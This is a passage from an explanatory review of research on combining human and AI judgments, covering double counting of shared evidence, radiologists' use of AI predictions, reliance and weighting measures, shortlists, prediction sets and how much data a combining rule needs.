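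At the opposite extreme, an AI that has all the human's evidence and more will always outperform the assisted human in this model. But the human then has nothing to add even under the optimal rule, so correlation neglect is not the reason to automate. Whether automation becomes the better choice depends on how much of what people know the AI eventually gets, which the theorem does not determine. These comparisons also leave out the cost of the human's time, which could justify automating earlier.

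Amin and colleagues point out that the conclusion also depends on people never changing how they use the AI. But that use can change quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This does not necessarily mean they used the AI better, since greater agreement could reflect either justified trust or weaker scrutiny, and patient mortality did not change.

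### Showing people only what is new

One way to fix double counting is to give people advice that doesn't repeat what they already know. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what humans miss.

In the example with an overlap of 2/3, suppose the AI showed the human the average of only the cues the human lacks. The three systems have 5, 10 and 12 such cues. The human's assumption of independence would then be correct, and the losses would fall to 0.462, 0.429 and 0.417. With the third system, the human and the AI together would again beat the AI alone, even if the AI alone used all its cues.

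These losses are lower than those of the optimal rule in the earlier table. The AI's usual output blends new and familiar cues into one number, and no user can fully separate them. Output restricted to new cues would score much worse on a benchmark, since with five cues the AI alone would have a loss of 0.857 instead of 0.667. Restricting the output is difficult because the designer has to know what the human has already taken into account, which differs between people and cases.

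### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

The most detailed evidence on double counting by experts comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023). In this study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, using patients from a set of 324 past cases at Stanford's hospitals.

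Radiologists in the experiment saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and it used only the image. For each possible condition, the radiologists estimated its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

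Most participants (159) read each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The last two groups show how the same person's judgment of the same patient changes when the AI's prediction is available.

Few of these patients had a definitive test result, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. One of their measures was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists in the study. A formula that combined the radiologists' unassisted judgments with the AI's predictions reached 0.88, so those judgments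 contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, so they clearly paid attention to the predictions. Yet their average distance from the expert standard did not shrink significantly, whereas clinical history reduced it by 4.0%. Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

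The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it gave a mid-range probability. They helped radiologists who were unsure, and hurt those who were already confident before seeing the predictions that the patient did not have the condition. Extra information cannot hurt an optimal user, so these losses must come from how radiologists used the predictions.

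To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI).

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the AI's prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. An optimal user has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to their own. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it treated the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own.

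A hypothetical patient shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist's own estimate for this patient is 20%, and the AI's is 40%. Compared with the base rate, the AI's estimate multiplies the odds by six. If it rests on the same shadow that the radiologist has already considered, it adds no information and the right estimate is still 20%. A radiologist who treated it as fully independent evidence would go up to 60%, and one who used the estimated weights would go up to 32%. An AI estimate that looks merely uncertain can therefore raise a low estimate that was already correct.

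Underweighting alone could not produce this harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who give full weight to their own evidence and too little to the AI's new evidence will sometimes keep a wrong decision, but will never change a decision that the optimal rule would keep. They also grouped the cases by the effect that correlation neglect should have. The AI reduced radiologists' distance from the standard by 0.095 on the probability scale in cases where neglect should push them in the right direction without overshooting, but increased it by 0.042 where neglect should push them in the wrong direction. A model with underweighting alone predicts an improvement in both groups.

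Underweighting the AI's evidence may partly offset the double counting of shared evidence. In the example with an overlap of 2/3, the weakest AI raised the human's loss from 0.500 to 0.507. If the human gave the AI's evidence only 0.3 times the weight of their own, roughly the ratio estimated for the radiologists, the loss would be 0.486 and the advice would help. Encouraging people to trust an AI more, without teaching them to discount shared evidence, could make their decisions worse.

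The evidence that radiologists underuse available information is stronger than the evidence for the precise mechanism. Agarwal and colleagues did not pre-register the comparison of updating models. Their estimate also assumes that radiologists' stated probabilities capture everything their evidence has in common with the AI's, and that seeing the AI's prediction doesn't change radiologists' own reading of the X-ray. Anchoring would violate the second assumption. The expert standard is less of a concern, because the main results held when it was constructed in several other ways. Individual radiologists also differed, and 48% did better on average with the AI.

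### Choosing who decides and what they see

If people cannot be taught to combine the evidence correctly, a designer can change which cases they decide and which predictions they see. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most of the radiologists' cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, although many more would if radiologists used the predictions correctly.

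*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a general method for choosing which cases to leave to the AI and which to give to people, without a model of human psychology. The designer measures V(x), the share of cases people decide correctly when the AI tells them that a statement is true with calibrated probability x. This share already reflects double counting, overconfidence and any loss of effort. On a yes-or-no question, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer lets the AI decide when that probability exceeds V(x) and gives the other cases to people.

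The shape of V(x) also determines how precisely to report the AI's probability to people. If V is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, people do best on average when they see the exact probability. If V is not convex, a vaguer message can work better over some ranges of x.

A two-stage experiment tested the method on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged statements based on Wikipedia with the help of probabilities from the language model GPT-4o, and they could search the web. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added information. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to follow it. The estimated curve was close to convex. In the second stage, new participants worked under five policies. The table includes the AI alone for comparison.

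| Policy | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without seeing the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People decide and see every exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probabilities | 74.9% |

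People who saw all the AI's probabilities did worse than the AI alone, so ordinary advice produced augmentation without complementarity. Dividing the cases between people and the AI produced complementarity, and showing people the AI's probabilities as well made little difference. The fifth policy, a form of deferral, loses almost nothing by not combining judgments within a case. Even a statistical rule fitted to people's reported probabilities and the AI's reached only 75.3%.

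To predict how people will do under an untried policy, the method relies on the assumption that the AI's message affects accuracy only through the probability x it conveys. Shared evidence can break this assumption, because accuracy can then differ between messages that convey the same x. Suppose the human and the AI always have exactly the same evidence. If the AI reports 50% because it is unsure, the human is also unsure and is right half the time. If the AI is certain but sends a vague message that conveys 50%, the human is also certain and is always right.

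In the fact-checking task, double counting was a small problem. The correlation between people's and the AI's probabilities was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. The first-stage data predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 percentage points. The largest prediction error was for people who didn't see the AI's probabilities. They did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people.

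In radiology, the dependence is much stronger because the radiologist and the AI examine the same image, so predictions for untested policies would be less reliable. Comparing the AI alone with people who see its exact probability is safer because researchers can measure accuracy directly, though the comparison still assumes that people behave the same way once the AI has taken over the easy cases. Where the two judgments are strongly dependent, a hospital deciding whether to withhold the AI's prediction would need to test radiologists without it, as the X-ray experiment did.

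The two studies disagree on why people respond too little to AI. The estimates for radiologists suggest that they gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky find that fact-checkers gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but were too sure of their own information. For example, 29% of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false were true. Telling people how accurate the AI is would do little to correct this overconfidence, but feedback on their own mistakes might help. Choosing between the AI and people by measured accuracy works with either explanation, because V(x) includes the effect of both mistakes.

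A later update of the fact-checking paper estimates the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Under the best division of work, people would still judge a substantial though much smaller share of statements, but accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided everything. This estimate combines the new model's probabilities with the V(x) measured for GPT-4o, so it assumes that people would respond to each probability in the same way, and be equally accurate, as they were with GPT-4o. If the statements that leave the stronger model unsure are also unusually hard for people, the gain would be even smaller.

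## Anchoring and misplaced trust in AI advice

In most workplaces, people see the AI's output before they decide. The advice may change their own judgment, and they must also decide how far to trust it in each case. Some people follow the AI too often or too rarely, while others follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

### How much to rely on the AI, and in which cases

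In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to measure the two problems separately. They assume that people answer before they see the AI's answer, then choose one of the two as their final decision. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients. The AI is right about 48 of the 60 patients with typical symptoms, but only 12 of the 40 with unusual symptoms. The doctor can see which patients have unusual symptoms.

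| How the 100 disagreements end | AI followed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the doctor's first answer | 0 | 40 |
| Always the AI's answer | 100 | 60 |
| AI for typical patients, doctor for unusual ones | 60 | 76 |
| Dr Adams: AI for a random 60% of each group | 60 | 52 |
| Dr Brown: AI for 40 typical patients, own answer for the rest | 40 | 64 |

The better party alone gets 60 answers right and the best rule gets 76, so the most that can be gained is 16. Dr Adams follows the AI as often as the best rule does, but gets fewer answers right than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, because it comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI. Dr Brown picks the cases well and gets more right than either party alone, but loses 12 right answers by following the AI too rarely, which is reliance loss.

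For someone who makes both mistakes, both losses depend on the best score anyone could achieve at that person's reliance level. The reliance loss is the gap between the best rule's score and this score, and the discrimination loss is the gap between this score and the person's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the available gain, which gives a discrimination loss of 1.5 for Dr Adams and a reliance loss of 0.75 for Dr Brown.

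Many studies instead use hindsight, counting every wrong AI answer a person accepts as over-reliance and every right one they reject as under-reliance. But even a person following the best rule in the example accepts 12 wrong AI answers and rejects 12 right ones, because they cannot tell from symptoms who is right about each patient.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the best decision rule would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the remaining loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong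 questions, so lowering people's general trust in the AI would have barely helped.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was much more accurate than they were. Even the best decision rule barely improved on the AI alone, so little complementarity was possible however well people used the AI's advice.

The best rule in these benchmarks can only choose between two answers, so a blend of the two could do better for numerical forecasts. The main analysis also treats the recorded cases as the whole population, which lets the "best" rule fit coincidences in the data and makes people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with cases grouped into broader types, which errs in the other direction, and reached the same conclusions.

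### The same weight in every case

Discrimination loss also arises when people blend their own predictions with an algorithm's. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied people who sometimes know something the algorithm does not. They hypothesised that people use naïve advice weighting, which means averaging the two predictions with the same weight whether or not they have useful private information.

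If w is the weight on the algorithm, the final prediction is

(1 − w)H + wA = A + (1 − w)(H − A).

The person therefore always moves the same fraction of the way from the algorithm's prediction to their own. That fraction is too small when the gap reflects private information, but the person should not move at all when it reflects only their misjudgment.

Suppose a planner and an algorithm predict weekly sales. In four weeks out of five, the algorithm is exactly right except for unpredictable random variation. In the fifth week, a promotion that only the planner knows about adds 40 units. The planner's forecasts include the promotion but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 units.

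| Forecast used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 320 |
| Planner alone | 100 |
| Equal weights every week | 105 |
| Best constant weight (0.24 on the algorithm) | 76 |
| Algorithm in ordinary weeks, planner in promotion weeks | 20 |
| Algorithm's forecast, plus 40 in promotion weeks | 0 |

The best constant weight produces complementarity, but most of the possible improvement requires treating promotion weeks differently from other weeks. The last rule performs even better because it uses the planner's private information without the planner's errors about everything else.

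In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. As expected, they tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which raised their error by 20% to 61%. In the second, participants could see which features the algorithm used, though not how it used them, and this lowered their error by 25%. Planners can use such a list of features to check whether the algorithm already accounts for the promotion. If it does, adding 40 would double-count it. The list therefore helps with correlation neglect as well as constant weighting.

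A third experiment tested an intervention that encouraged people to stop averaging and instead adjust the algorithm's prediction using only their private information, like the last rule in the table. The intervention reduced error by 34%. These results support the proposed mechanism well, because each remedy targets the distinction that constant weighting ignores. However, planners at work may find it harder than participants did to tell private information from a hunch.

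Field data suggest that planners act on hunches. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, cite a study of four supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, which found that small adjustments to algorithmic forecasts tended to reduce accuracy, while large ones tended to improve it. One explanation is that planners make large changes when they know something specific and small ones when they don't.

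### What happens when the forecaster has already moved

People's final answers can depend heavily on advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made an initial forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast in each of 32 rounds. In rounds with a single adviser, they gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to advice from "enterprise AI" and 0.55 each to advice from "personal AI" and a human expert. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert.

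A second measure, the average of how far each participant moved towards the advice, is only 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. Rounds with a large gap between the forecast and the advice have more influence on the first measure, so people may have moved proportionally further in those rounds. If so, the weight was not strictly constant. The two measures also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.

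In the running example, suppose the forecaster gives the model a weight of 0.55, well above the optimal 0.32 at an error correlation of 0.5. This weight is still inside the tolerance interval and gives a loss of about 0.94, against 1 for the forecaster alone. But if an organisation treats the resulting forecast as an independent judgment, it may combine it with the model's forecast again, using the weight of 0.32 that would have been optimal for the forecast made before the advice. The model's total weight then becomes 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.55 = 0.69, and the loss rises to 1.04.

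At an error correlation of 0.8, a much smaller move towards the model is enough to do damage. If the forecaster moves only 30% of the way and the organisation then applies the optimal weight of 0.08, the loss is also 1.04.

An organisation can undo a constant pull towards the model's forecast if it knows the size of the pull. If it knew that the forecaster always moved 55% of the way, it could calculate the original forecast from the final one and the model's. It could not do this if the pull varied unpredictably from day to day. The simplest protection is to record the forecaster's own forecast before showing the advice.

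The evidence is less clear on whether answering first also improves the person's final decision. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's assessment together with the question, and the other gave an answer first and could then revise it. The two groups were about equally accurate. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first did somewhat better relative to what their information allowed, because the baseline, which is the performance of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, was slightly lower in that condition.

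### Shortlists and anchored rankings

An AI can also influence a decision by narrowing the options. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, analyse an algorithm that ranks n items and shows its top k to a human, who must choose one of them. The items could be possible diagnoses, one of which is correct. If k is 1, the algorithm decides alone, and if k is n, the human does.

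Their main results use the Mallows model of noisy rankings, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φd), where d is the number of pairs of items it puts in the wrong order. A larger φ therefore means greater accuracy. The human and the algorithm each draw a ranking, and the human chooses the item on the shortlist that is highest in his or her own ranking.

The first theorem is that if the human's and the algorithm's rankings are independent and equally accurate, a human choosing from the algorithm's shortlist of two is always more likely to pick the best item than either is alone. With three items and φ = 1, each alone ranks the best item first 66.5% of the time, while the human choosing from the shortlist picks it 69.3% of the time. When the algorithm doesn't rank the best item first, it often ranks it second, so the human, whose ranking is independent, may still choose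 it.

The proof matches each case in which the human rescues the best item with one in which the human wrongly rejects it. It turns the first case into the second by swapping the best item with the algorithm's top-ranked item in both rankings. With a shortlist of two, this swap removes exactly one error from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the human's. Because the human and the algorithm are equally accurate, the rejection is never more likely than the matching rescue, and in some cases it is less likely.

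The shortlist works better when the human is the more accurate party. With φ = 1.3, either party alone succeeds 74.2% of the time. If the human has φ = 1.3 and the algorithm has φ = 1, the shortlist succeeds 74.3% of the time, just above the human alone. If the roles are reversed, it succeeds 71.4% of the time, well below the algorithm alone. (One of the paper's lemmas states the opposite order, but the surrounding text and this calculation both support the conclusion that the human's accuracy matters more.) For three items, Donahue and colleagues show that if the human's φ is at most 1, complementarity is assured when the algorithm's φ exceeds the human's by up to 1%. If the algorithm's φ is at least 1, complementarity is impossible when it exceeds the human's by 0.15 or more. Shortlists are therefore a poor way to involve a human who is clearly less accurate than the AI.

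Anchoring breaks the assumption of independence. In the model, a human who sees the algorithm's order draws a ranking π with probability proportional to exp(−φD), where

D = (1 − w) × d(true order, π) + w × d(algorithm's order, π),

and d now counts the pairs on which two rankings differ. The weight w measures the strength of the pull. For three items, a shortlist of two and φ = 1 for both parties, direct calculation gives the following results.

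| Pull towards the algorithm's order, w | Best item chosen |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 1 | 55.2% |
| Algorithm or human alone | 66.5% |

A pull of about 0.22 is enough to eliminate the gain. Donahue and colleagues prove that with a pull of w = 1, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however long the shortlist is and however accurate the human and the algorithm are. In their simulations of weaker pulls with five items, complementarity was still possible when the pull was weak or the shortlist was short. Simulations with a different noise model gave similar results.

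Under this formula, however, an anchored human is hurt by the algorithm's mistakes but gets no help from its correct rankings. When the algorithm's order is correct, both distances in D are the same, so the pull makes no difference. At w = 1, the human has no independent information and copies the algorithm's ranking with random errors. This human chooses the best item 55.2% of the time, while someone who copied without errors would choose it 66.5% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that copying with errors is harmful, not that people who trust an AI's ranking must do worse than the AI.

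A designer who wants independent judgments from the human and the AI could show the shortlist in random order or ask for the human's ranking first. Either option removes the anchor, but not the errors that the human and the AI share because they rely on the same evidence.

### An inventory game with language-model advice

In Baek and colleagues' inventory study, students with AI advice outperformed both the AI and their own unaided play on average. The students, who were all in a class, managed the stock of three real fashion products, choosing how much to order in each period. They earned a margin on each unit sold and paid to store leftovers.

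A standard formula recommended order quantities based on past demand and the stock on hand and in transit. A language model could override the formula using the product description, the calendar and recent events. The 69 participants were meant to play each product once, with a different form of assistance each time. Some did not finish, which left 187 plays. The score is profit as a share of the revenue from meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

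| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Human, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Human, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

The human who saw both the formula's and the language model's recommendations did best, with statistically significant advantages over the model alone, the model with occasional guidance, and the "human alone". The "human alone" still had the formula's advice, so the study measures what the language model adds for someone who already has that advice.

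Baek and colleagues distinguish complementarity for individuals from the usual kind, which they call population-level and which compares averages. The team's advantage over the better party, calculated for each product and then averaged, was 0.05, or about 10%.

Individual-level complementarity requires a person to score higher with the AI than either the person or the AI scores alone. Population-level complementarity can occur even if nobody achieves this. Suppose the AI scores 0.5, half of the people score 0.3 alone and the other half score 0.7. The weaker people adopt all the AI's advice and so score 0.5, while the stronger ones ignore it and still score 0.7. The average with the AI is then 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the AI alone and 0.5 for the people alone, although each person has only matched the better of their own score and the AI's. An employer would still welcome this result, because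 the right people relied on the AI without anyone having to test them.

No participant played the same product both with and without the language model, so the study could not measure individual complementarity directly. Baek and colleagues prove a lower bound instead. For each person, let a be the better of the person's score alone and the AI's score, and let b be the person's score with the AI. For any score s, the share of people with b > a is at least

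(share with a ≤ s) − (share with b ≤ s).

If 70% of people have an a of at most 0.5, but only 40% have a b of at most 0.5, then at least 30% must have moved above 0.5 by working with the AI. The best bound comes from the threshold s that makes the difference between the two percentages largest.

| Product | Average individual gain (95% interval) | Estimated minimum share who gain (95% interval) |
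|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| 2 | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
| 3 | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

Baek and colleagues describe the estimated shares as conservative. The theorem gives a conservative bound if the two distributions are known, but here each is estimated from only about 21 plays. The largest difference between two small samples tends to exceed the true difference. Even two samples of 21 from the same continuous distribution would show a largest gap of 17 percentage points on average. The gap expected by chance is somewhat smaller here because many values of a equal the AI's score. The estimate also can't be negative, so an interval that excludes zero is little evidence of a real effect. The result for the first product is fairly convincing, but the results for the other two are not.

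Luck also inflates the share of people who gain. The AI's score is its average over 100 runs, while each person played once. Someone who altered the AI's orders at random would sometimes score above this average and count as having benefited. This may partly explain why 30% or more could gain on the second product even though the average effect was slightly negative.

The participants' overrides suggest that skill also contributed. In the third game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock in transit. The language model did not always detect this, and participants raised their orders above its recommendation in the later periods. With the second product, a blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more towards autumn. Participants thus deviated from the recommendation in cases where they knew or noticed something useful, which constant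 weighting cannot do.

### Forecasting with a good and a deliberately biased assistant

If people misjudge how far to trust an AI, bad advice from it should make their judgments worse. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* by collecting forecasts from 991 online participants in November 2023. The participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as a stock index and the number of refugees reaching Europe by sea.

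Two groups had access to GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the leading language models. One group's assistant was instructed to follow established principles of good forecasting, while the other's was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. The control group had an older, much weaker model that was instructed not to forecast. Everyone had to consult their assistant at least once.

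When asked for forecasts directly, the biased assistant overestimated refugee arrivals by 471% and the month's output of AI papers by 322%, while the well-prompted assistant was off by 20% and 55%. Yet the groups that used these assistants both did better than the control group.

| Average error (lower is better) | Control | Well-prompted assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
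| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

With all six questions included, the two GPT-4-Turbo groups did not differ significantly. When Schoenegger and colleagues excluded a question about Bitcoin's computing power, on which the well-prompted assistant did not help, that assistant had a small but significant advantage. They chose to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so the comparison is exploratory.

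Participants evidently did not just copy the assistants' forecasts. The biased assistant's direct forecast for the number of commercial flights was 46% too high and the other assistant's was only 4% too low, but the group with the biased assistant had the smaller error. Participants may have discounted implausible numbers, or the assistants may have given them different numbers in conversation. They may also have benefited from background facts and reasoning, which even a biased assistant can provide.

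The trial cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not record forecasts made before the conversation. It also cannot show complementarity, because it had no group without AI and did not compare participants with the assistants' own forecasts on the same error scale. It does show that a strong assistant helped more than a weak one that refused to forecast.

The average may hide some serious failures. Participants could type any number, and outliers would have dominated the averages, so Schoenegger and colleagues removed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end in every group, not only in the control group as planned. If the biased assistant led a few people to absurd forecasts, this step could have removed those forecasts. The model is also almost three years old. More capable models would probably give better advice, but they might also make bad advice harder to recognise, so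 a biased assistant built on a newer model may not be as harmless.

### Recommendations designed around the human's response

If advice helps in some cases and harms in others, a designer can choose when to give it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) model how a recommendation changes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hire an applicant. They compare the decision a person would make after each possible recommendation with the decision they would make without one. They assume that someone who would have made the recommended decision anyway still makes it after seeing the recommendation. Under this assumption, a recommendation changes the decision only when the person follows it and would have decided differently without it.

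Suppose a manager working alone judges 75% of experienced applicants and 60% of new graduates correctly, while an algorithm judges 60% of experienced applicants and 80% of new graduates correctly. The two groups are equally large.

| Policy | Manager follows every recommendation | Manager follows a random half |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend in every case | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Recommend only for new graduates | 77.5% | 72.5% |

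The manager alone is right 67.5% of the time and the algorithm alone 70%. Giving the manager a recommendation in every case cannot outperform both, but withholding recommendations for experienced applicants does, even if the manager complies only half the time. Training an algorithm purely for accuracy would not lead to this policy, because the algorithm's accuracy does not depend on what the manager would have done without it. The same reasoning explains why Agarwal and colleagues would withhold the AI's prediction from radiologists in many cases.

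McLaughlin and Spiess use an online experiment with a simulated hiring task to argue that their framework can explain why some recommendation algorithms led to better decisions than others. Explaining observed differences is weaker evidence than successfully predicting them, because several explanations may fit the same results. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive algorithms that minimise the worst-case loss when training data are limited.

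The design also needs responses to stay stable when the policy changes. A manager may start to take silence to mean that the algorithm is unsure, or may pay more attention to rare advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), an AI system learned to give advice mainly when its assessment was likely to be more accurate than the person's initial prediction. People responded more strongly to this selective advice than to constant advice. The paper's conjectured explanation is that people tune out constant advice. If so, compliance measured under constant advice will underestimate compliance under selective advice.

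Selective advice improved on earlier methods in that study. People who received it were about as accurate as the algorithm, so in accuracy the advice achieved augmentation but not complementarity. However, they scored significantly better than the algorithm on measures of fairness.

### Prediction sets

Another remedy leaves the choice to the human but removes options that are probably wrong. The AI provides a shortlist, called a prediction set, whose length depends on the AI's confidence. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to set how improbable an option must be to be left out, so that on average the set contains the right answer in, say, 95% of new cases. This guarantee holds even if the AI's probabilities are not calibrated, but the new cases must come from the same population as the past ones.

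The guarantee covers the set, and the human still has to choose from it. If the human may not choose anything outside the set, then

team accuracy = (share of sets with the right answer) × (share of those cases in which the human picks it).

Suppose a human alone is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and the sets of options the AI offers contain the right answer 95% of the time (95% coverage). To match the AI, the human must pick correctly from at least 89.5% of the sets that contain the right answer. Whether people reach that rate depends on how they choose. Removing wrong options helps if a person who would have picked the right answer from the full list still picks it from a shorter one. Someone with a fixed personal ranking, as in the shortlist model without anchoring, will do so. Someone who treats the AI's first-listed option as the likely answer, or who stops thinking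 carefully because the list is short, may not.

High coverage also doesn't guarantee high team accuracy. Suppose the AI gives diagnoses A, B and C calibrated probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. The doctor picks the right diagnosis 60% of the time when choosing between A and B, which look alike, and 95% when choosing between A and C.

| Set shown | Right answer in the set | Doctor's final accuracy |
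|---|---|---|
| A only | 60% | 60% |
| A and B | 85% | 51% |
| A and C | 75% | 71% |
| A, B and C | 100% | at most 65% |

The upper limit in the last row assumes that adding an option never makes the doctor more likely to pick the right one. The best set omits the second most probable diagnosis because the doctor cannot use it well. The standard method would never produce this set because it adds options in order of probability. A designer can instead choose the set by predicting how the human will pick from it, as Donahue and colleagues note in their comparison with research on conformal prediction by Straitouri and colleagues.

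Such a design needs data on which options each kind of user confuses. It also prevents the doctor in the example from diagnosing B, even after noticing a sign of it that the AI missed. Letting the doctor choose outside the set would make that diagnosis possible, but accuracy would then also depend on whether the doctor does so in the right cases.

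## Learning the combining rule from limited data

Building prediction sets around a doctor's typical mistakes requires a record of those mistakes. Most other rules that adapt to their users require similar records, and so does estimating the best weight for averaging two forecasts. When the record is short, a fitted rule can do worse than a crude one that uses no data. The amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the available gain.

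### The cost of estimating one weight

Suppose an organisation has n past cases with the forecaster's prediction H, the model's prediction A and the outcome Y. The cases are independent, and both parties' errors average zero. To estimate the best weight on the model, the organisation can regress the forecaster's miss, Y − H, on the gap between the two forecasts, A − H:

ŵ = Σ(A − H)(Y − H) / Σ(A − H)².

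As derived earlier, a weight w adds D(w − w*)² to the lowest possible loss o, where w* is the best weight and D is the variance of the gap. The estimate ŵ misses w* by chance, with a variance of about o/(nD). The expected extra loss is therefore about

D × o/(nD) = o/n.

D drops out because two effects cancel. When the forecasts differ a lot, a wrong weight adds more error to the combined forecast, but the data also let us estimate the weight more precisely.

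On average, the fitted rule beats a fixed weight w₀ once o/n is smaller than the fixed weight's own penalty. The break-even number of cases is

n₀ = o / (D(w₀ − w*)²).

| Fixed rule to beat | Cases needed, correlation 0.5 | Cases needed, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster alone (weight 0) | 7 | 324 |
| Weight of 0.1 on the model | 14 | 3,600 |
| Equal weights | 22 | 11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a week of daily forecasts is enough for the fitted weight to improve on the forecaster alone. At 0.8, the available gain is only 0.003, so the same improvement takes until case 324, most of a year. The fitted weight overtakes equal weights much sooner at this correlation, but the forecaster alone is still better than both at that point. The guess of 0.1 is so close to the best weight of 0.077 that fitting would take about ten years of daily forecasts to improve on it.

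These numbers are approximate. With normally distributed errors, the exact extra loss is o/(n − 2), which adds two cases to each entry. The numbers are also averages over the samples an organisation might have. When the fitted rule breaks even on average with the forecaster alone, it does better in about two-thirds of samples but worse by a larger margin in the rest. The formula also assumes that the best weight stays the same and that the blend's errors have the same spread whether the forecasts are close together or far apart. Five forecasts about the same event count as fewer than five separate cases.

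Each additional quantity to estimate adds roughly another o/n. If the parties have no bias, correcting for a constant bias as well as fitting the weight therefore roughly doubles every number in the table. Blending five sources requires fitting four free weights, and using separate seasonal weights restarts the count each season.

Restricting the weight to between 0 and 1 reduces the extra loss from estimating it on limited data. With 30 cases at a correlation of 0.8, the fitted weight is negative about 38% of the time. Replacing negative weights with zero cuts the expected extra loss from 0.033 to about 0.018, which is still more than the available gain. The restriction does harm only when the best weight lies outside the range, as it does at a correlation of 0.9.

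### Why simple averages are hard to beat

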